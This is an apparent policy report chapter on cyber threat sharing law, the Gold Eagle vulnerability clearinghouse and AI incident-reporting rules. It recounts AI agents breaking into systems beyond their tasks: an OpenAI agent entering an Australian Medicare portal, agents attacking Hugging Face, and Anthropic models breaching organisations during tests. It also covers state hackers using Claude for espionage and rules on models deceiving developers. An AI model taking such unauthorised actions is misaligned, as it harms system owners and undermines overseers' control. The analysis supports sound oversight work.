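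In an emergency, people often phone someone they know. A lab's security chief may call a counterpart at another lab, an FBI agent or the NSA, whose partnerships under NSPM-11 include intelligence sharing. This is fast, but it depends on personal contacts, which a new company lacks and which disappear when an official resigns. A more regular arrangement is Anthropic's commitment to give federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, reported in SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

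### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several legal reasons for withholding information, but it doesn't require anyone to share it. Economists have also modelled commercial reasons for withholding information. The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA, which was created later.

It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's address or a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a patch. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lists the main protections:

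- Liability: a company that monitors its network or shares indicators as the Act prescribes has protection against lawsuits for doing so.
- Antitrust: competitors may work together on cybersecurity without breaking competition law.
- Disclosure: information that a company gives the government stays confidential. A member of the public cannot obtain it with a freedom-of-information request, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights.
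- Regulation: agencies may not use what a company shares as grounds for enforcement action against its lawful activities.

These protections have conditions. Before sharing, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. With narrow exceptions, a company is also protected from lawsuits over reports to the government only if it sends them through the Department of Homeland Security's system. A lab that contacts the NSA directly may therefore have less protection than one that uses that system, even though the NSA may be the agency best able to help.

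The Act protects the sharing of information about an attack, but not the security failure that allowed it. If a lab left a server open and hackers stole customers' data, the customers could still sue. It is also unclear how far the Act protects a cloud provider that closes a customer's account because of a warning. Wiley Rein lists the use of defensive measures among the protected acts, but a court might not count ending a paying customer's contract as a defensive measure.

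AI creates another gap because the Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Distillation attacks break terms of service by definition, and an attacker may carry one out entirely through paid accounts. Using false identities or stolen cards would probably bring a campaign within the Act, but a company's lawyers would have to make that case before the company compared accounts with a rival. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for issues such as distillation.

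### Two lapses and a December deadline

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, before Congress renewed it to the end of September 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Another stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026. That bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (ExecutiveGov, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

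The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026, but due to expire within days. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported in November that 35 business associations had urged Congress to keep that provision. But Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that lawmakers were increasingly anxious that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, because of disputes over the Iran war and the bill's total of more than $1 trillion. Another stopgap bill could include another short extension of the Act.

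Hardly anyone opposes the Act itself. The obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any such renewal to include a ban on government pressure over social-media posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials. That agency's contacts with social-media companies during the Biden administration angered Paul. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, which should make a long renewal easier.

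The lapses seem to have done less harm than industry predicted. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in what companies share, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That matters more for AI than for older industries, because a bank that has exchanged warnings for fifteen years already has contracts and habits in place, while a lab setting up its first sharing programme has to persuade its lawyers that the protection won't soon lapse again.

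### GTG-1002, from detection to publication

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Over the next ten days its staff worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude model for espionage against about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November.

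This order makes sense. The organisations under attack could do the most with an early warning, by checking their own records and shutting the intruders out. The authorities could compare the accounts with what they already knew about the group. The public could wait, since an early announcement would have prompted the attackers to cover their tracks. But Anthropic did not name the organisations or the authorities, or give a date for each notice, so outsiders cannot check how quickly it warned any particular victim.

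Anthropic's public report did not include indicators of compromise, such as addresses, domain names or file fingerprints, which security companies usually publish so that other defenders can search for them in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Critics also could not test the attribution to China or Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. An outside reviewer might have caught this large error.

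Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding details. An investigation may still have been running, victims often insist on confidentiality, and the company could have shared the indicators privately with those who needed them. It also had commercial reasons to publish, since the report advertised Claude's capabilities and recommended AI for defence. The basic story is still credible, because few companies would invent an embarrassing misuse of their own product. The 80 to 90% figure deserves more caution, because it comes only from the company that sells the model. An independent firm could have examined the logs under a confidentiality agreement and published a short statement of what it could confirm.

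The 2015 Act was in force during the ten-day investigation but lapsed from 1 October until the shutdown ended on 12 November. Nothing suggests that the lapse delayed the report. But the Act would not have protected any follow-up exchanges with other companies in those six weeks about what Anthropic considered the first large espionage campaign run mostly by AI.

### Gold Eagle, from report to repair

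Software flaws need a different procedure, because reports go mainly to the software's maker. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling anyone else. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the maker and the finder announce the flaw at the same time, so that users learn of it when they can do something about it.

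AI has strained this system. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* says that Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found 10,000 significant flaws in one month. Much of the affected code is open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain in their spare time. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Order 14409 required. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Defense Department.

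**Intake.** Reports come in through VINCE, a web platform for disclosure cases built by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center. Anyone may submit one, anonymously if they wish, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Official descriptions at launch presented VINCE as the way into Gold Eagle, but ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that screens bulk reports from AI and opens a VINCE case for those that qualify. A person who has found one flaw by hand should still use VINCE directly.

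**Removing duplicates.** If three companies point similar models at the same program, they will often find the same flaws. Gold Eagle is meant to merge their reports and to stop participants from scanning the same code in the first place. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside Gold Eagle will keep scanning what they like. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

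**Validation.** Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real. Maintainers used to receive many plausible but false reports generated by AI, but Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thinks this worry is "a bit outdated" because users have become much better at sorting their results. Checking still takes time, and Moussouris worries that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 reports that each take two hours to check, the checking would take 20,000 hours, which is full-time work for 125 analysts. If 40% of the reports were duplicates and software removed them first, 75 analysts would be enough.

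The clearinghouse has to decide which flaws are most urgent. The government has an advantage in this because it knows which industries foreign hackers are studying. At a conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris objects that no single list from a central office can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. At least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on urgent updates can give different results for different organisations.

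At Gold Eagle's launch, an official promised that a team of industry and government engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). But Gold Eagle can't order companies or volunteers to fix anything. The law firm Foley Hoag therefore expects CISA's directive to have more effect, because the directive gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix critical flaws (*The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*, Mondaq, 2026).

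**Distribution.** A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that when Gold Eagle opened, its administrators were still building a system to send out information about flaws without leaking it. Cloud providers can patch their own services for millions of customers overnight, but a customer who rents a bare server has to install the patch.

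### Whether the clearinghouse helps

Gold Eagle's defenders emphasize its scale. Cairncross promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that a small town's water company can't run its own search for flaws, but it can use the results of somebody else's. Even Lorenc, who doubts that many people will report flaws to the government first, thinks it has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

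Industry had started three similar schemes before the launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat offer Lightwell. Stamos sees no need for the government to join them. That seems too strong, because no private scheme has the government's knowledge of foreign hackers or its contacts with every water company. But a fourth scheme gives a volunteer with one bug report another place to consider sending it.

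The more serious objection is that the hard part is repairing flaws, not finding them. Moussouris cites Anthropic's public tally of the flaws it has reported. One figure in her post shows that makers had repaired 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws, while another, from a dashboard that had not changed since 22 May, puts the number repaired at 27. Either way, more than nine in ten were still unrepaired. A clearinghouse that speeds up reporting without paying for repairs would add to the backlog.

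Hostile intelligence services would also want access to a large store of unrepaired flaws. In 2003 the security firm NGSS accused the CERT Coordination Center of passing on the firm's findings. On 17 September 2026 CISA replaced VINCE with a new version, VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The information may not be safer there. Moussouris notes that CISA once left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

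The choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse has also drawn criticism. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris says researchers and software makers trust the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, with which they have worked for decades. Trust matters because companies take a risk when they report a flaw in their own product before it has a fix. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO that companies had been given little detail about how the government would protect them. He cited SolarWinds, whose security chief the Securities and Exchange Commission sued after Russian hackers got into the company's software. The White House relies on the 2015 Act for this protection and said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed. Wiley Rein suggests contracts with participants could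 fill any gap in protection.

There is little public evidence of Gold Eagle's results. The White House said on launch day that the programme was receiving and ranking flaws, but did not name the companies taking part. The official announcements of July and August did not say how many flaws had been repaired. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Moussouris had advised the government to record repair times at the start so that anyone could later tell whether they improved. Publishing totals of flaws received, confirmed and repaired would not help attackers.

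### Who gets the strongest models first

The models that find these flaws can also help attackers exploit them, so someone has to choose the trusted partners that get the models early. Under Order 14409, the government and developers select these partners together. Two labs had their own early-access programmes.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. It chose the launch partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in free use to cover their early searches.

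OpenAI's Daybreak programme combines its GPT models with a tool that checks and repairs code. The company has relied more on vetting applicants than on picking a fixed group. Under a scheme it started in February 2026, individual security researchers could prove their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of their staff, to get access to a model that refused fewer security requests. This lets in more small defenders than Glasswing does, but it requires OpenAI to vet thousands of strangers, some of whom may have genuine documents but intend to misuse the model.

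The defensive benefit depends on how long the head start is and how quickly the partners work. If they find flaws at a steady rate during the head start, then

Share of flaws repaired before public release = (head start − repair time) / head start

If partners get a model 30 days before everyone else and each repair takes 20 days, they fix a third of the flaws they find before the general release. If repairs take seven days, they fix about three-quarters. Faster repair therefore helps as much as a longer delay, and it doesn't cost the lab any sales. When partners fix shared software such as Linux, they also protect everyone else who runs it, including hospitals that didn't get early access to the model.

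The chosen companies also gain commercially. A security company can build products on the model months before its competitors can, and a bank can tell its customers that it has searched its systems with a tool other banks can't get. The cloud providers in Glasswing could check their services early, while smaller providers had to wait. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, so it would be hard to prove that the choice was purely about security, even if it was.

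Most of the organisations named would probably qualify under any fair criteria, because so much of the world runs on their software. It is harder to judge whether a regional power company, a small security firm or a European bank should qualify, and those left out can't find out why or what they would have to change. In a piece published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, which makes it impossible to assess whether an organisation qualifies. She proposes that NIST write criteria based on an organisation's function, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA.

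Such criteria could include how many people depend on an organisation's systems, whether it has staff to fix the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep the model from leaking. They could also require partners to share fixes to common software within a set time, which would reduce the partners' commercial advantage without reducing the benefit to defence. Secrecy is a weak argument against publishing the criteria, because attackers would learn little from a rule that large power companies qualify, and a government could still keep the partners' names confidential.

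Published criteria would also protect labs from pressure. Gold reported that in the summer of 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. When officials can influence who receives a valuable product and there are no written rules, a company denied access may suspect political motives, and the lab has no document to prove otherwise.

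## Reporting an incident to the authorities

Labs and cloud providers can mostly choose whether to pass on a warning about an attacker or a software flaw. But for some failures, a law or contract requires them to send an incident report, a notice to an authority that an AI system or its security has failed in a way the rule defines. Few of these rules cover the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, when labs' own models got into other people's computers. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal, and the government heard about it in September.

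A company that has such an incident must recognise it, preserve the records, work out which duties apply, notify the right people, correct its first report as the facts change, and tell those affected. It may have to send the first notice within hours, before it understands what happened.

### Recognising the event and keeping the records

A company needs a written list of events that staff must report to its security and legal teams, so that an engineer who sees a strange log entry doesn't have to decide whether a statute covers it. A lab's list would include the loss of model weights, an intrusion into its training systems, a customer getting serious help from a model with an attack, and a model reaching a computer it had no permission to use.

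An incident caused by a lab's own AI agent is easy to miss. An intruder may trip the lab's intrusion alarms, but an agent carrying out its assigned task uses accounts and connections that the lab gave it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring since the June incident. Xinhua reports in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) that staff can now stop training if a model accesses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

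A cloud provider is best placed to recognise failures of its own service, such as a forged login or a stolen disk. Its contract with a lab should name a contact at each company and set a time limit for passing on news of an incident. Most reporting deadlines start when the reporting company learns of the incident, so a cloud provider that is slow to tell a lab can delay the lab's report without either company breaking the law.

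The lab should then save the agent's instructions, the full transcript of its actions, the network logs, any alerts, and a record of how staff responded to them. It should also keep a copy of the exact model version, because further training will change the model and investigators may want to repeat the task. If the model ran on rented hardware, the lab has to ask the cloud provider immediately to stop deleting the relevant logs.

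Some rules set minimum retention periods. The US Defense Department's standard contract clause requires contractors to keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days. The proposed federal rule for critical infrastructure would require organisations to keep records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). These duties begin only after somebody notices the incident. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Australian incident, and a company that deleted such logs after 30 days would no longer have had them by then.

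### Deciding which duties apply

Cybersecurity laws usually require the organisation whose systems were attacked to report incidents. The newer AI laws require the model's developer to report them, but only if the harm is very serious.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It defines four "critical safety incidents":

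- somebody steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under California's AI safety law, a catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The report must give the date and nature of the incident, and the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government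 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). The bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley exempts the reports from the state's public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Trump administration wants a single federal law instead, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is in tension with the Act.

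The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026.

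The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became US law in 2022, but no one has to report under it until a detailed rule is in place. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for that rule and two later targets. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

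Cloud providers have older reporting duties. In the EU, national laws implementing the NIS2 directive cover them, including American providers that sell in Europe. In the United States, a provider that sells to civilian agencies must follow the incident procedures of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. A separate clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, covers defence contractors and subcontractors.

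| Rule and status in late 2026 | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers | Death or injury from compromised weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent threat | State Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; state may share with other authorities | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
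| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State public-records law and its exemptions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice: in force | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, rights, property or infrastructure; the code adds serious cyber breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
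| CIRCIA: awaiting final rule | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including IT | Substantial cyber incident at the organisation; ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom | CISA | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests; limits on use by regulators | Subpoena, then court action |
| EU NIS2: in force through national laws | Cloud and data-centre providers, among others | Significant incident affecting their service | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National authority or response team | Authority may inform the public where necessary | For the most important companies, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
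| FedRAMP procedures: in force | Cloud providers selling to US agencies | Suspected or confirmed incident in the approved service | One hour from identification | Customer agencies, CISA and FedRAMP | Reports go to the government | Suspension or loss of approval |
| DFARS clause: in force | Defence contractors and subcontractors | Incident affecting protected defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | Department must protect the contractor's proprietary information | Contract remedies, or a fraud claim for false statements |

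Labs must report incidents under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. Cloud providers must report under NIS2 and FedRAMP, and will probably have to report under CIRCIA too. The defence clause applies to either kind of company if it holds a relevant contract. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about a cyber incident within four days of deciding that it is material. A company that is both a lab and a cloud provider, such as Google or Microsoft, might have to report the same incident to one authority as a cloud provider and to another as a lab.

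A large area is not clearly covered by any rule in the table. If a lab's model breaks into a stranger's server and hurts nobody, the American AI laws will usually not apply because the harm is too small, and the cybersecurity laws put any duty to report on the server's owner. A cloud provider that hosted the model has no duty to report what its customer's software did, but it could tell California, because SB 53's reporting channel is open to the public as well as developers (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The rules also leave a gap for near misses, where a model tried to get out and failed. In Britain, the House of Commons business committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls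 for an AI Safety and Security*).

### When the clock starts

All the incident-reporting deadlines in the table start when the company becomes aware of an incident rather than when it happens, but the rules define that awareness differently. California's deadline starts on "discovering" the incident, and CIRCIA's starts when the organisation "reasonably believes" that one occurred. The EU code's starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred, as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025).

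These differences could move the reporting deadline by weeks. Suppose an engineer sees evidence of a break-in on Monday, on Wednesday the security team thinks a break-in is likely, and three weeks later lawyers confirm it. Under CIRCIA's wording, the 72 hours would start on Wednesday at the latest. A company could argue that under New York's wording they start only when the lawyers confirm the break-in. A regulator can ask whether a belief would have been reasonable on a given date, but the company largely decides when to make a determination.

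"Discovery" is even harder to define when the intruder is the company's own model. A lab's software records its agent's actions as they happen, so the lab's servers may hold a full account of the break-in from the start, before anyone has read it. Australian officials could say that OpenAI held the evidence in June. OpenAI could reply that the evidence was somewhere in 50 petabytes of data, the amount its review covered according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Both sides would accept the same facts but disagree about how thoroughly a company must search its own records.

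A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives labs a reason to check for incidents less often. A lab that checks its agents' transcripts every night may have to report an incident within days, while one that checks them once a year can stay silent for months and still meet every deadline. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require labs to monitor agents that can reach the internet and to read the results promptly.

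Automated monitoring also makes it harder to decide when the reporting clock should start. In OpenAI's review, AI tools flagged suspicious material and people then examined it. If the clock starts with the flag, every false alarm starts it, but if it starts only when a person agrees with the flag, a company can delay reporting by leaving flags unreviewed. A regulator could allow a fixed time for the human check, say two days, and start the clock when that time ends, whether or not anyone has done the check.

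Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said on 15 October that the company contacts an affected organisation "immediately" once it is confident that it has identified an incident. He did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, had said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the big AI companies to share details at once. Lehane reasonably pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to know as soon as the company does. The EU's NIS2 directive provides for both by requiring a short warning within a day and a full report within a month of the incident notification.

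### Notifying, correcting and telling those affected

The first notice should be short. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what New York will require: the date, why the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. If a model broke into a system, the system's owner also needs the addresses of the machines involved, the times of access, the files the model read or changed, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions right away.

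The notice also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Many agencies publish an email address where outside researchers can report software flaws, and staff work through those messages in order. A lab that knows its model has already been inside a system should telephone both the agency's security centre and the national cyber authority, and put the word "intrusion" in the subject line of its email. It can collect the phone numbers in advance for each country where it operates.

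First reports are often wrong. Anthropic had to correct its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign after a day, and Microsoft left a mistaken explanation of its 2023 email breach uncorrected for months. A company can limit the harm from such errors if it distinguishes what it can prove with its logs from what its staff infer, and dates each version of its report. CIRCIA's proposed rule would require an organisation to file a supplemental report when it learns something new. New York lets a company distinguish between what it controlled and what a third party controlled, according to Berman and Oberfield. That would help a lab whose cloud provider holds some of the evidence.

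The owner of the affected system should hear about an incident before the authorities do, or at the same time, and the public should hear later, as in the GTG-1002 case. OpenAI lets organisations found in its review decide whether to be named, and otherwise describes its findings in general terms. This is considerate to victims who would be embarrassed, and it also suits OpenAI, because an incident gets less attention when no victim is named.

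### The Medicare portal, June to December 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate data. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and the agency Services Australia runs the portal. The agent reached public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had accessed patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

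Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, show who knew what and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time:

- 19 June, about 4 to 5 am: the agent enters the portal. In the United States it was still 18 June, the date most accounts give.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
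- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 pm: the agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: they confirm the flaw. The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).
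- 19 September: by now the news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained about the delay and the public mailbox. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

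The email was fairly good. It explained how the model had got in and what it had read, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it like any other flaw report. OpenAI had a better opportunity to raise the breach when Marles met Sam Altman. That meeting took place about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, which compiles other outlets' reports. It is not public whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

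None of the laws in the table required OpenAI to report. If they had applied, and their reporting periods had started on 12 August, the email of 10 September would have missed every deadline.

| Deadline | Report due | How late the email was | Why the rule did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour (FedRAMP) | 12 August | 29 days | Covers cloud services that US agencies buy |
| 24 hours (NIS2) | 13 August | 28 days | Covers the operators of affected services in the EU |
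| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 15 August | 26 days | Not yet in force; nobody was hurt |
| 72 hours (CIRCIA) | 15 August | 26 days | Not yet in force; the duty would fall on the organisation attacked |
| 72 hours (DFARS) | 15 August | 26 days | Covers protected US defence information |
| Five days (EU code, cyber breach) | 17 August | 24 days | Probably outside its scope, since the harm was small and the victim Australian |
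| 15 days (SB 53) | 27 August | 14 days | No death, injury or catastrophic harm |

SB 53's provision on deceptive models comes closest to applying, but public accounts describe an agent getting past the portal's restrictions, not deceiving OpenAI. Australia had no reporting rule of its own for such cases. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* reports that disclosure was at the companies' discretion.

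The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notice it for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days without telling Australia, and the government's own handling took the last nine. A rule requiring OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours of noticing it would have saved 26 days. Better monitoring at OpenAI or an alarm on the portal could have saved up to twice as many.

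At the October hearing, Kwon repeated the company's apology and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Lehane admitted the company "should have been a lot faster". On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice, which included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised mandatory reporting, independent evaluation of frontier models and a new AI safety regulator. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asked officials to consider time-bound reporting and set no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so a lab whose agent entered an Australian agency's server in December 2026 would still have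 no specific duty to report it to anyone.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it was looking for similar incidents. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage give the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

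The attack on Hugging Face was easier to notice because it involved hundreds of agents and the target was a technology company that monitors its own servers. At Services Australia, a single agent broke into an old portal and left within about an hour. Governments can't count on victims to notice break-ins that quiet. But Hugging Face's report helped Australia too, because it led OpenAI to search its past runs. This is a good reason to require companies that report one such incident to look for similar ones.

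Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself. On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. The earliest evaluation took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The announcement therefore came at least 13 weeks later, compared with 12 weeks between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. Anthropic disclosed another case in September, bringing the total to four by Infosecurity Magazine's count.

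The comparison is rough, since a public announcement can come well after a private notice to the victim. An announcement also doesn't show when the company found out, the date that would matter under nearly all the laws in the table. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the model acted, when the company noticed, and when it told the system's owner. A regulator could then tell whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it.

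### Too many reports, unclear thresholds

Companies object that broad reporting duties will overwhelm the authorities with reports. Many comments on CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork, clearer terms and better alignment with other federal rules (MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*). Letting one report satisfy several agencies would partly address this, and CIRCIA allows it where another agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

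AI agents could make the volume of reports worse. Suppose a lab carries out a billion training and evaluation runs a year, and one in a million produces an odd connection to an outside system. Reporting each one would send the authority 1,000 reports a year from that lab alone, most of them false alarms. In the Medicare investigation, for example, Albanese said the agent might have interacted with three other health and crime-statistics sites, but Marles later said those contacts appeared "entirely normal".

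A high threshold prevents a flood of reports but leaves cases like the Medicare one unreported. SB 53 is meant to capture catastrophes, and its definition makes sense for that purpose. It is less useful for early warning, because the harmless break-in in June and a harmful one next year could have the same cause. The thresholds also require judgements that a company can't make in the first few days. An engineer can tell from a log that a model read files on a stranger's server, but not whether this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

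A better rule would require a report whenever a lab's model gains access to a system without the owner's permission, because the lab can observe this. The lab would report the access within 72 hours, however small the harm, and include failed attempts and unusual connections in a monthly summary. It would still have to report some trivial cases, such as an agent opening a page that the owner had forgotten to protect, but a one-page form would limit the work involved.

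### Fear of enforcement and protected reporting

Fear of punishment is the harder obstacle to overcome. Protected reporting limits what an authority may do with a report, to encourage organisations to report incidents rather than hide them.

The Australian committee's final report proposes barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies are legally required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. The committee also wants clear reporting deadlines. Its recommendations do not change current law.

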